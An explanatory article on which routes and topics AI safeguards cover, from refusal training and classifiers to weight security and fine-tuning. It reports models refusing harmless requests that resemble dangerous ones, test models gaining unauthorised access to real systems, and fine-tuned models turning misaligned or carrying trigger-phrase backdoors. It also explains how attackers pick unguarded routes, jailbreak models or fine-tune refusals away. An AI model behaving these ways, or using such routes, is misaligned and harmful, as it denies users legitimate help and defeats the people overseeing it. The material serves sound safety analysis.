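# Which parts of an AI system its safeguards cover: single products or the whole system

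## What it means for a safeguard to cover part or all of an AI system

Safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to stop people from misusing a model and to stop the model from taking harmful actions that no one asked for. Some are part of the model's training. Others are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, or controls on who can use it. A safeguard can cover all of an AI system or only part of it. For example, a filter for questions about nerve agents may run in a company's chat app but not in the programming interface through which other firms use the same model.

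How much of an AI system a safeguard covers matters more as the number of ways to access the model grows. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced access through four ChatGPT subscription plans, through its API (an application programming interface, which lets other people's software send requests to the model) and through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

### Model, system and product

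People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms often ambiguous. They define a model narrowly, as trained parameters and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. The parameters are mostly weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes in requests and delivers answers, and the configuration that connects the parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and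 content processing.

A product is all or part of a system that a company offers to a group of customers with a name, a price and terms of use. One model can be used in dozens of products, many of which may belong to other companies.

Sun and colleagues decide whether a part belongs to the model by asking whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. Lists of forbidden words and standing instructions written in plain text fail that test. A filter that is a small neural network is harder to classify because it has learned parameters. Sun and colleagues leave its classification open in their table of parts, but elsewhere they treat output filters as belonging to the system.

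Companies' own documents don't always distinguish a model from the system around it. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but switched to "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. So when a company says its model has a certain protection, readers may need to ask whether that protection is in the weights or in the system around them.

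Three more terms are needed to talk about reach:

- A surface is a way for people or programs to use a model, such as a chat app, a voice mode, an API, a coding agent or a cloud reseller.
- A route is a complete path to the model: a surface, an account type and the settings that apply to it. A free account and a business account in the same app can be two different routes.
- A configuration is the same weights offered under a particular set of safeguards, sometimes with a product name of its own.

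### The path of one request

Suppose somebody opens a chat app and asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. In a typical arrangement, six things happen.

1. The server looks up the account. It may check whether the person has logged in, which plan they pay for, whether they are likely to be under 18, and whether earlier behaviour has marked the account as risky.
2. The server adds the system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the developer, to the user's text.
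3. An input classifier scans the request. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a target category, such as chemical weapons. If the request scores too high, it stops here.
4. The model generates an answer, or declines to give one because its training has taught it to.
5. An output classifier scans the answer. Some classifiers do this while the text is still being generated, and can cut it off partway.
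6. The server writes the exchange to a log, which software or people can review after the user has the answer. This later review is offline monitoring.

A question about bleach would normally pass through all six steps without the user noticing any of them.

Real systems vary the order of these steps and merge some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence in which a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little computation, scores each exchange. Only exchanges that score above a threshold go to a second classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This defence added roughly a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that ran a single classifier on every exchange. It refused 0.05% of production traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so it blocked at most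 that share of traffic by mistake. A harmless request that a safeguard flags or blocks is called a false positive.

The log can reveal things that the earlier steps miss. A classifier that looks at one exchange at a time may not detect a harmful task that a user splits into innocent-looking steps or spreads over several accounts. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends stored logs as an inexpensive way to find such patterns and to learn what the classifiers miss. It also warns that many users would prefer that their conversations not be stored.

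### Three families of safeguard

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These figures measure only this layer of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, explains that its jailbreak evaluations attack the main model directly, with the production safeguards switched off. An attacker using ChatGPT would also have to get past the classifiers.

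Monitoring includes input and output classifiers as well as offline review. The Frontier Model Forum gives Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service as an example. Automated classifiers flag content for possible abuse, and authorised Microsoft employees review it when the classifiers are not confident enough. People are better at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow and far too few to read everything.

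Security controls limit who and what can access the model, and what the model can access. For example, OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and restricts access to them. Other security controls include identity checks and sandboxes, which are closed environments that keep a model away from the internet or sensitive files.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards more finely, into five groups. Two of them fall outside these families: removing dangerous knowledge from the model, for instance by filtering its training data, and helping outside defenders, such as those who screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Forum also notes that developers rely more on some layers so they can rely less on others, so a model with better-trained behaviour might need fewer restrictions on access. This only works on routes to the model where the remaining layer is running.

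### Four ways to limit a safeguard

A developer can apply a safeguard to only some of its products. For example, ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after long sessions, which makes sense in a chat app but would make very little sense in an interface for programmers.

A developer can also limit a safeguard by channel, meaning whether requests and answers are typed or spoken, and whether they go through the developer's own service or a reseller's. Sometimes a safeguard covers every channel but works differently across them. For example, Astra has a monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model and can pause a task. In ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. In the API, according to OpenAI, the task simply stops.

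Limits by topic are probably the most common, since a classifier needs a target category. Security measures can also be limited by topic. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest level of security for workloads involving Astra or its cyber models, and for all other cyber-related work, but not for everything the company runs.

A safeguard can be stricter for some users than for others. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk, and it applies stricter rules on several subjects to users who are, or seem to be, under 18. OpenAI also planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, an example of trusted access, in which vetted users get a configuration with fewer safeguards. The stricter refusals come partly from training, so even a safeguard inside the weights can vary by user if the surrounding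 system gives the model information about the account.

A safeguard is "product-limited" if it applies only to named products, channels, topics or groups of users. It can have any combination of these limits. The break reminder, for example, applies to one product and one group of users. A system-wide safeguard applies on every route to the model, including those that staff, contractors and testers use.

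Safeguards that cover the whole system are hard to find outside the weights, but the same Astra monitor comes close. OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company added it to all tool-using inference in Astra's external deployment, at "significant compute cost", and that it parallels the monitoring of internal use. Tool-using inference means runs in which the model can act through something like a browser or a code terminal. That statement does not cover plain text answers that involve no tools.

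### Route coverage and topic coverage

A safeguard's coverage can mean two things. Route coverage is the share of routes, or of traffic, on which the safeguard runs. Topic coverage is the share of harmful requests in its target category that it catches. The two are independent. A filter can be very good at catching the requests it targets but run on only half the routes, and testing the filter alone would not reveal that gap.

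An invented developer, Tarn, illustrates the difference. Tarn has one model and five surfaces. Each surface has one account type and one group of settings, so there are five routes. All the entries and percentages below are made up.

| Safeguard at Tarn (invented) | Chat app | Voice mode | API | Cloud reseller | Internal research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 60% | 10% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
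| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account check | Yes | Yes | Yes | By the reseller | Staff login |
| Weapons classifier on requests | Yes | Yes, on a transcript | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons classifier on answers | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Offline monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Encrypted weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | By the reseller | Yes |

Each gap has a reason. Voice mode produces speech directly, so there is no text for the output classifier to scan. The reseller promises its customers that Tarn will never read their data. Tarn's researchers study dangerous answers, which would be hard if a classifier blocked them. Only refusal training applies in the same form on all five routes, because it is built into the model's weights.

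Take the weapons classifier on answers. It runs on two routes out of five, which is 40% of routes, but those two carry 80% of the traffic. Tarn could quote either number honestly. Now suppose that the classifier catches 95% of the harmful answers it scans. If harmful requests are spread across the routes in the same way as ordinary ones, it catches

$$0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76,$$

or 76% of the total. But people who want help with a weapon have a reason to look for the route without a classifier. If half of the harmful requests go through the reseller and the other half through the chat app, the share falls to 0.50 × 0.95, or 47.5%. If all of them move to the reseller, the classifier catches nothing, although its topic coverage is still 95% and its route coverage is still 80% of ordinary traffic. Whatever protection is left comes from refusal training and from the reseller's own checks.

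Tarn might then decide to let vetted biologists use the API without the weapons classifiers. The weights stay the same, but this adds a configuration and a sixth route, so the table needs another column. Formal criteria for coverage have to account for such additions and for the choice between counting routes and counting traffic.

### The question in dispute

People disagree about how much of an AI system safeguards should cover. Those who favor narrow safeguards argue that every extra check takes computation and time and blocks some harmless work, so a developer should put checks where there is a known threat and relax them for people with a legitimate need. Others favor covering the whole system, arguing that nobody can list every misuse in advance and that a person blocked on one route can try the next, so one unguarded route can make the safeguards on all the others ineffective.

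Evidence supports both sides. The Frontier Model Forum reports that detection systems tuned to catch nearly everything often refuse harmless queries and slow the service down. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. The burden varies a good deal between safeguards, though, as the fortyfold saving in *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests. On the other side, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an initiative that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The report finds that attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate, and concludes that developers may need several layers of defence to prevent certain harms. Tarn's reseller route has very few safeguards beyond refusal training.

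## Where a safeguard sits decides what it reaches

At Tarn, the invented developer, refusal training applies in the same form on all five routes because it is in the model's weights. Most other safeguards sit outside the weights and cover less of the system. A safeguard's position also determines what can switch it off and what it takes to extend it.

### Refusal training goes wherever the weights go

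Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on requests it should decline, using example refusals or rewards for refusing. Every copy of the model then refuses in much the same way, whether it runs in a chat app, in a reseller's data centre or on somebody's laptop. Refusal training takes no extra work to extend to a new way of accessing the model, and it adds no separate check to each request.

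Changing a safeguard trained into the model is expensive because the developer has to retrain the model, test it again and replace every copy in use. If customers have downloaded the weights, their copies keep the old safeguard.

Jailbreaks and further training can both defeat refusal training. A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, but further training alters them, so its effect lasts for as long as anyone uses that copy of the model.

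Refusal training is also hard to confine to a topic. Even if a developer trains a model only on examples about nerve agents, the developer can't control what the model generalises from them. The most striking evidence of how far narrow training can spread comes from experiments that taught models a bad habit rather than refusal.

### Narrow training with wide effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further. The fine-tuning data consisted only of 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it.

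The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave users dangerous advice. On a wider set of questions registered in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

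In control experiments, models trained on secure code showed no such effect. Models trained on examples with the same insecure code, but in which the user asked for it for a legitimate reason such as a computer security class, didn't show it to any meaningful degree either. So the insecure code alone doesn't account for the change, which seems to depend on what the exchanges imply about the assistant's intentions.

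Another version of the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the phrase, but the misalignment returned when the phrase was present. Training can therefore tie a behaviour to a condition, as OpenAI tries to do when it trains Astra to refuse more requests from high-risk accounts. It also follows that a test that omits the condition can miss a side effect completely.

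Other groups have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also reproduced the effect and found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour. An extended version of the original study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates of misaligned answers as high as 50% in some models.

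The experiments show that training on one subject can change a model's behavior on others, so a developer who adjusts refusals in one area has to test the model in other areas too. They don't show that teaching a model to refuse questions about weapons makes it malicious, because their training data portrayed an assistant acting against its user, and refusal training data doesn't.

### Refusals that spill over to harmless requests

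The usual side effect of refusal training itself is milder. The model declines requests that merely resemble those it learned to decline. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Meta's Llama 2, without any system prompt, flatly refused 14% of them.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) did the same thing on a larger scale in *OR-Bench*, with 80,000 machine-written prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Across 32 models from eight families, those that refused more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings.

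Both tests consist of borderline cases, so the refusal rates are much higher than in ordinary traffic, and many of the models are now old. A correlation across models also doesn't prove that a developer must accept the trade-off within one model, since better training data could improve both numbers. But the trade-off is easier to manage in a classifier. If a classifier blocks too much, the developer can raise its threshold in an afternoon or switch it off on one route. By contrast, a model trained to refuse too much does so on every route until the next training run.

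### System prompts belong to one product

A system prompt, by contrast, is easy to write and quick to change, but it applies only where the server adds it to a request. Anthropic, for instance, publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps and notes that they don't apply to its API. Customers who build on an API normally write their own.

A system prompt can have a large effect. When Röttger and colleagues ran Llama 2 with Meta's original system prompt, the share of safe prompts that the model refused outright rose from 14% to 38%. Most of those refusals therefore came from a paragraph of text that anyone running the model could delete.

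System prompts are useful in an emergency because they can be changed quickly. In plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described changing the model's prompt as a stopgap for when it couldn't immediately patch its defences against a new jailbreak. The change has to be made separately in each product.

Extending a system prompt to another product takes little more than copying it and processing the extra text with each request. Keeping control over the instructions is harder. A business customer who has paid to build a tax assistant may not necessarily accept Tarn's instructions at the top of every conversation, and may add conflicting ones. Even when the prompt is in place, it works only to the extent that the model follows it, and a persistent user may persuade the model not to.

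### Classifiers and monitors cover only the traffic sent to them

Classifiers are harder to get around by persuasion, because they are separate programs that check the model's answers and can still catch one that a user has talked the model into giving. But a classifier has no effect on a request that never passes through it.

Somebody has to connect the classifier to each route, including routes on other companies' servers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's real-time classifiers are consistent across its own and its partners' environments, and its offline monitoring also runs on all of them, with some differences in technical implementation.

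Developers sometimes switch classifiers off deliberately. Anthropic exempts vetted customers from certain classifier actions, but reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. Developers also turn safeguards off to test what a model can do without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models being evaluated without cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In another case, the gap appears to have been an oversight. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web covered this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

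Offline monitoring can detect harmful exchanges more accurately than a real-time classifier because it has more time and can use more computation, but it also requires the developer to keep the conversation. Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider stores nothing. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets, offering zero data retention to every customer would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Anthropic finished an internal report on the question in March 2026. In May it decided against setting a new public goal, though it said it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models.

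Extending a classifier mostly takes computation, which grows with the traffic it checks. Anthropic described the overhead of its 2025 classifiers as moderate, and the later design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* greatly reduced it. For offline monitoring, storage and privacy may be bigger problems than computation. A customer who chose a provider because it promised to keep no records could leave if that promise changed.

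More ambitious monitoring tends to start with only part of the system. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) aims by January 2027 to automate investigations that look for patterns of attack across many users. It will start with cyber attacks on some of its product surfaces. A coordinated group that spread its work over other surfaces could escape those investigations at first, even if classifiers checked every message.

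### Account checks bind one provider's customers

An account check can stop a request before the model processes it. It can also use information that a classifier doesn't get from a single message, such as a customer's employer or past violations. Anthropic's vetting for classifier exemptions, for example, covers whether an organisation is legitimate, has basic security measures, and has complied with the usage policy in the past.

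All of this applies only to people who have an account with the company doing the checking. Suppose Tarn bans a customer for trying to design a pathogen. The customer loses access to the chat app, voice mode and the API. The cloud reseller runs its own accounts, so the customer may be able to sign up there the same day and reach the same model. A rival developer wouldn't know about the ban either, unless Tarn told it.

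Extending account checks therefore requires agreements between companies. Tarn could require the reseller to apply the same rules. Anthropic, for example, lists uniform access controls among its measures for partner environments. Sharing the names of banned customers would reach further, but it raises privacy problems, and a researcher banned by mistake at one company could lose access everywhere.

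An account check's usual weakness is that it verifies the account and not the person using it. People share passwords, steal API keys and open new accounts under other names. A reseller's customer may have customers of its own, whom neither the reseller nor the developer has vetted.

### A stolen copy carries none of the outer layers

All the safeguards outside the weights depend on the developer or a partner running the model. Someone who steals the weights can run them on other hardware with no system prompt, classifier, log or account to suspend. The model's trained refusals remain, but the thief can make unlimited attempts to get around them or can train them away.

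For this reason a developer can't secure the weights product by product. Tarn's chat app and its reseller use copies of the same file. If Tarn guards its own copy closely but the reseller is careless, a thief can steal the reseller's copy and get the model behind all five surfaces. A developer can't secure the weights topic by topic either. A weapons classifier may be enough to handle weapons requests on a route it covers, but anyone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including its harmful capabilities.

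Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out. According to Anthropic's announcement, the deployment half of the protections is narrow and aims to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other half, the ASL-3 Security Standard, protects the model's weights, so it covers whatever the model can do.

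Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. Company devices run only approved software. Partners who host the model must have equivalent controls. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the standard called for.

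One of the controls takes advantage of the size of the weights. Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave the computing environments that hold them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model's weights take up one terabyte and that the limit is ten megabytes per second. Copying the weights out over the network would then take

$$t = \frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{7}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

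or about 28 hours. At a tenth of that rate it would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Text answers are tiny by comparison, so a limit of this kind can slow a thief without slowing customers much. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time. The control does nothing against somebody who walks out with a disk.

### Which attackers the ASL-3 standard leaves out

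The standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

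Among insiders, the standard covers only those Anthropic calls basic insiders, who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process the weights. It excludes sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state.

Until May 14, 2025, that exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic amended the policy in the same month that it first applied the standard. Its reasoning, given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that the CBRN threat the standard addresses involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on nearly everything than from theft. Because relatively few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic judges that they don't change the level of risk significantly.

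This argument is reasonable for an insider who sells a copy to one buyer who keeps it secret. It is weaker if the thief publishes the weights. The number of possible thieves then matters less, because a single theft would give the unguarded model to anyone with suitable hardware.

Anthropic has since changed the policy around the standard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under earlier versions the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped fixed lists of controls for future levels. The version in force since July 2026 keeps "ASL-3" as a name for existing protections, which Anthropic promises to maintain or improve, though the specifics may change.

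For more capable models, the policy makes recommendations to the whole industry, and these cover some of the attackers that the ASL-3 standard excludes. If AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, a developer would probably need security close to level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to withstand most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. If AI could automate research, the recommended controls would have to protect even against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

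Anthropic's plans are still changing. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and planned to run some of its models in them soon. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it was building more of its own. Anthropic says it can keep its protections rigorous but cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

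### Openly released weights keep only what training put there

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can legally run their own copies, which they would otherwise have to steal. The developer may also offer a recommended system prompt and a free classifier, and a company that hosts the model can use these or add its own. But whoever runs a copy decides whether to use such safeguards, and a person who wants help with a weapon has no reason to. Trained refusals are the only safeguard built into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove the refusals.

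In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered copies of open models from Meta and Google and got answers about weapons and malware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Google replied that the removal of refusals was a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its own models before release.

Developers of open-weight models have to put most protections in place before they publish the weights. Meta assesses what its open models can do, and a person close to the company told the newspaper that it withholds versions that pose a catastrophic risk unless it can mitigate that risk. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for its open GPT-OSS models. Restoring that knowledge is harder than removing a model's refusals, because someone has to find the knowledge and teach it to the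 model. Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher at the University of Chicago, objected that a model without this knowledge might fail to recognise when someone is using it maliciously.

Open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading closed models within six to twelve months, according to The Irish Times. If that continues, a classifier on a closed model can keep a particular capability out of reach for perhaps a year. After that, people may be able to get similar help from an open model that has no classifier.

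### What customer fine-tuning does to trained refusals

Fine-tuning access falls between API access and an open release. The customer uploads training examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the API. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so classifiers, logs and account checks can keep running. But fine-tuning changes the model's refusal training, which is the safeguard with the widest reach.

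In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of the refusal training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also fine-tuned models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small version of Llama 2. These models are old, and providers have since added checks, but the Alpaca result matters because an honest customer could weaken a model's refusal training in the same way without noticing.

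Anthropic's baseline protections, which predate ASL-3, include two checks on fine-tuning products. The company filters the customer's data for harmful content, and it runs automated tests on whether the resulting model has become less harmless. It switches these checks off only in a few extremely low-risk cases involving its own staff.

Filtering the training data and testing the finished model can both miss problems. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on code with undisclosed flaws. The data contained no hateful text or weapons instructions, so a filter for obviously harmful content could easily have passed it. Testing the finished model is more promising because it measures behaviour directly, but the trigger experiment shows that a model can pass a test and still misbehave. Anthropic wrote that its tests of whether attackers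 can extract dangerous help might be difficult or impossible to pass if it released the weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access.

If Tarn offered fine-tuning, its coverage table would need a new column for each customer's model, and the entry for refusal training could no longer be a plain "Yes". Tarn could compensate by requiring its classifiers on every fine-tuned model. That would add computation and might frustrate customers who wanted fine-tuning because the standard model refused too much of their legitimate work.

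### The layers compared

| Layer | Default reach | Usual point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Every copy of the weights, including stolen and published ones | Jailbreaks; further training, sometimes by accident |
| System prompt | One product | Another product or customer leaves it out; the model stops following it |
| Real-time classifier | Traffic that the operator sends through it | A route without a connection to it; an exemption or test setting |
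| Offline monitoring | Stored traffic | Contracts that forbid storage; the answer has already reached the user |
| Account check | Customers of one provider | New or stolen accounts; resellers and rival providers |
| Security of the weights | Every copy that the developer and its partners hold | The least secure host; insiders with access; no effect after publication |

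## Limiting safeguards to named topics, and whether misuse can be foreseen

A classifier that runs on every route can still miss most kinds of misuse, because it flags only the subjects its developer trained it to flag. Developers usually keep that list short, betting that they know in advance which misuse matters most.

### From a threat to a filter

Building a classifier starts with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to cause harm, what they want to do and what help they would need. Anthropic's filters follow a design from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which explains how to get from a threat model to a working classifier.

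Sharma and colleagues begin by writing a list in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. Part of it describes what the classifier should block, such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals for chemical weapons. The rest describes what the classifier should let through, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications. They consider the permitted entries essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

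A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for the entries on the list. Software translates the examples, paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The researchers also add ordinary harmless exchanges collected from contractors, not customers.

Much of the work in training a safety classifier involves harmless prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly released classifier whose developers also started from a written constitution. Of its roughly 1.26 million example prompts, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to the line, and 17.2% are everyday requests. A classifier trained only on clearly harmful and everyday requests would have no reliable basis for classifying a farmer's question about how to store fertiliser.

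The finished classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. One way to choose the threshold is to decide first what share of ordinary conversations the classifier may refuse. In most of its tests, *Constitutional Classifiers++* set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

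Sharma and colleagues tested a classifier for chemical weapons on jailbreak attempts held out of its training. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifier, compared with 14% without it. The classifier also raised refusals on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A developer can aim the classifier at a different threat by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining it.

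### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the main public account of such a filter in use. It covers the classifiers released with Claude Opus 4. The report's threat model is an individual or group with basic scientific training who wants to make and use a CBRN weapon. Anthropic developed this threat model with outside experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and keeps the details internal.

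Anthropic assumes that such people would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works on one question would be of little use to them. They would need one that works on nearly every question in the field and doesn't make the answers much worse. Anthropic calls this a highly effective universal jailbreak, and the classifiers are mainly meant to make one hard to find.

According to Anthropic, the measures don't address subjects other than CBRN or defend against jailbreaks that aren't universal. They also don't try to stop people from getting single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent. Even within CBRN, Anthropic at first aimed the classifiers only at biological weapons, which it believed accounted for the vast majority of the risk.

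All this was a forecast, because Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready, and start improving them, before a model needed them. It also had no solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons to learn from. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if the forecast is wrong, for instance if an attacker needs only a little help or builds a weapon in a different way.

### How much of the topic the classifiers catch

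Before release, Anthropic ran the classifiers on several sets of biology questions. It counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's answer.

| Test | Contents | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Public questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT | Virology questions, without some clearly hazardous material | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | Anthropic's own trial, related to planning an attack | 100% |

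Anthropic did not aim for the classifier to block 100% of the questions in WMDP or VCT. The benchmarks' creators left out the questions closest to the threat because publishing them would be a hazard. Many of the remaining questions are only related to the subject, and the classifier may be right to let them through. A classifier that blocked every WMDP question might simply be blocking microbiology in general, so the 64.6% figure isn't really a measure of topic coverage.

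The 100% figure is more relevant to the threat. But Anthropic wrote both the trial and the list behind the classifier, so if it overlooked a path to a weapon when writing the list, that path is probably missing from the trial too.

To gauge how hard the classifiers are to beat, Anthropic also looked at a public challenge in which people tried to get past an earlier version trained on chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic warns that the deployed classifiers may be easier to beat, because they are smaller and aren't allowed to block as many harmless requests.

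Even a successful jailbreak may not help much. Anthropic asked 24 people with a scientific background but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet. Eight had a model without safeguards and did significantly better than the internet group. The last eight had a guarded model and an expert-developed jailbreak for it, and they did no better than the internet group despite having an extra day. The groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautions against assuming the same of other jailbreaks. Still, the evidence that these classifiers work on their chosen target is fairly good.

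### What one retraining did to harmless biology questions

When somebody finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can retrain the classifier on variations of it written by a language model. To test this, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack exercises and split them by date. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes.

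The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On GPQA-bio, the biology part of a set of graduate-level science questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought this was probably because the classifier blocked more general biology, and expected that extra harmless examples from advanced biology would help.

A rate of around 20% may seem hard to square with the 0.05% of traffic that the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused. But few people ask a chatbot graduate-level biology questions. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is of this kind, and that a filter blocks 20% of those and nothing else. It then blocks

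$$0.001 \times 0.20 = 0.0002,$$

or 0.02% of all traffic. A developer could truthfully publish that number while virologists gave up on the product.

Filters can also block text that has little to do with their subject. In a comment on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, one reader reported that Claude Opus had stopped mid-sentence while explaining how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reader guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter.

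### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Because harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate filter can block many harmless requests for each harmful one. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, receives 10 million requests, and one in 100,000 is a harmful request about biological weapons, for a total of 100. If Tarn's filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

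The filter stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. With $p$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ for the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ for its false positive rate, the ratio is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{rp} \approx \frac{0.0005}{0.95 \times 0.00001} \approx 53.$$

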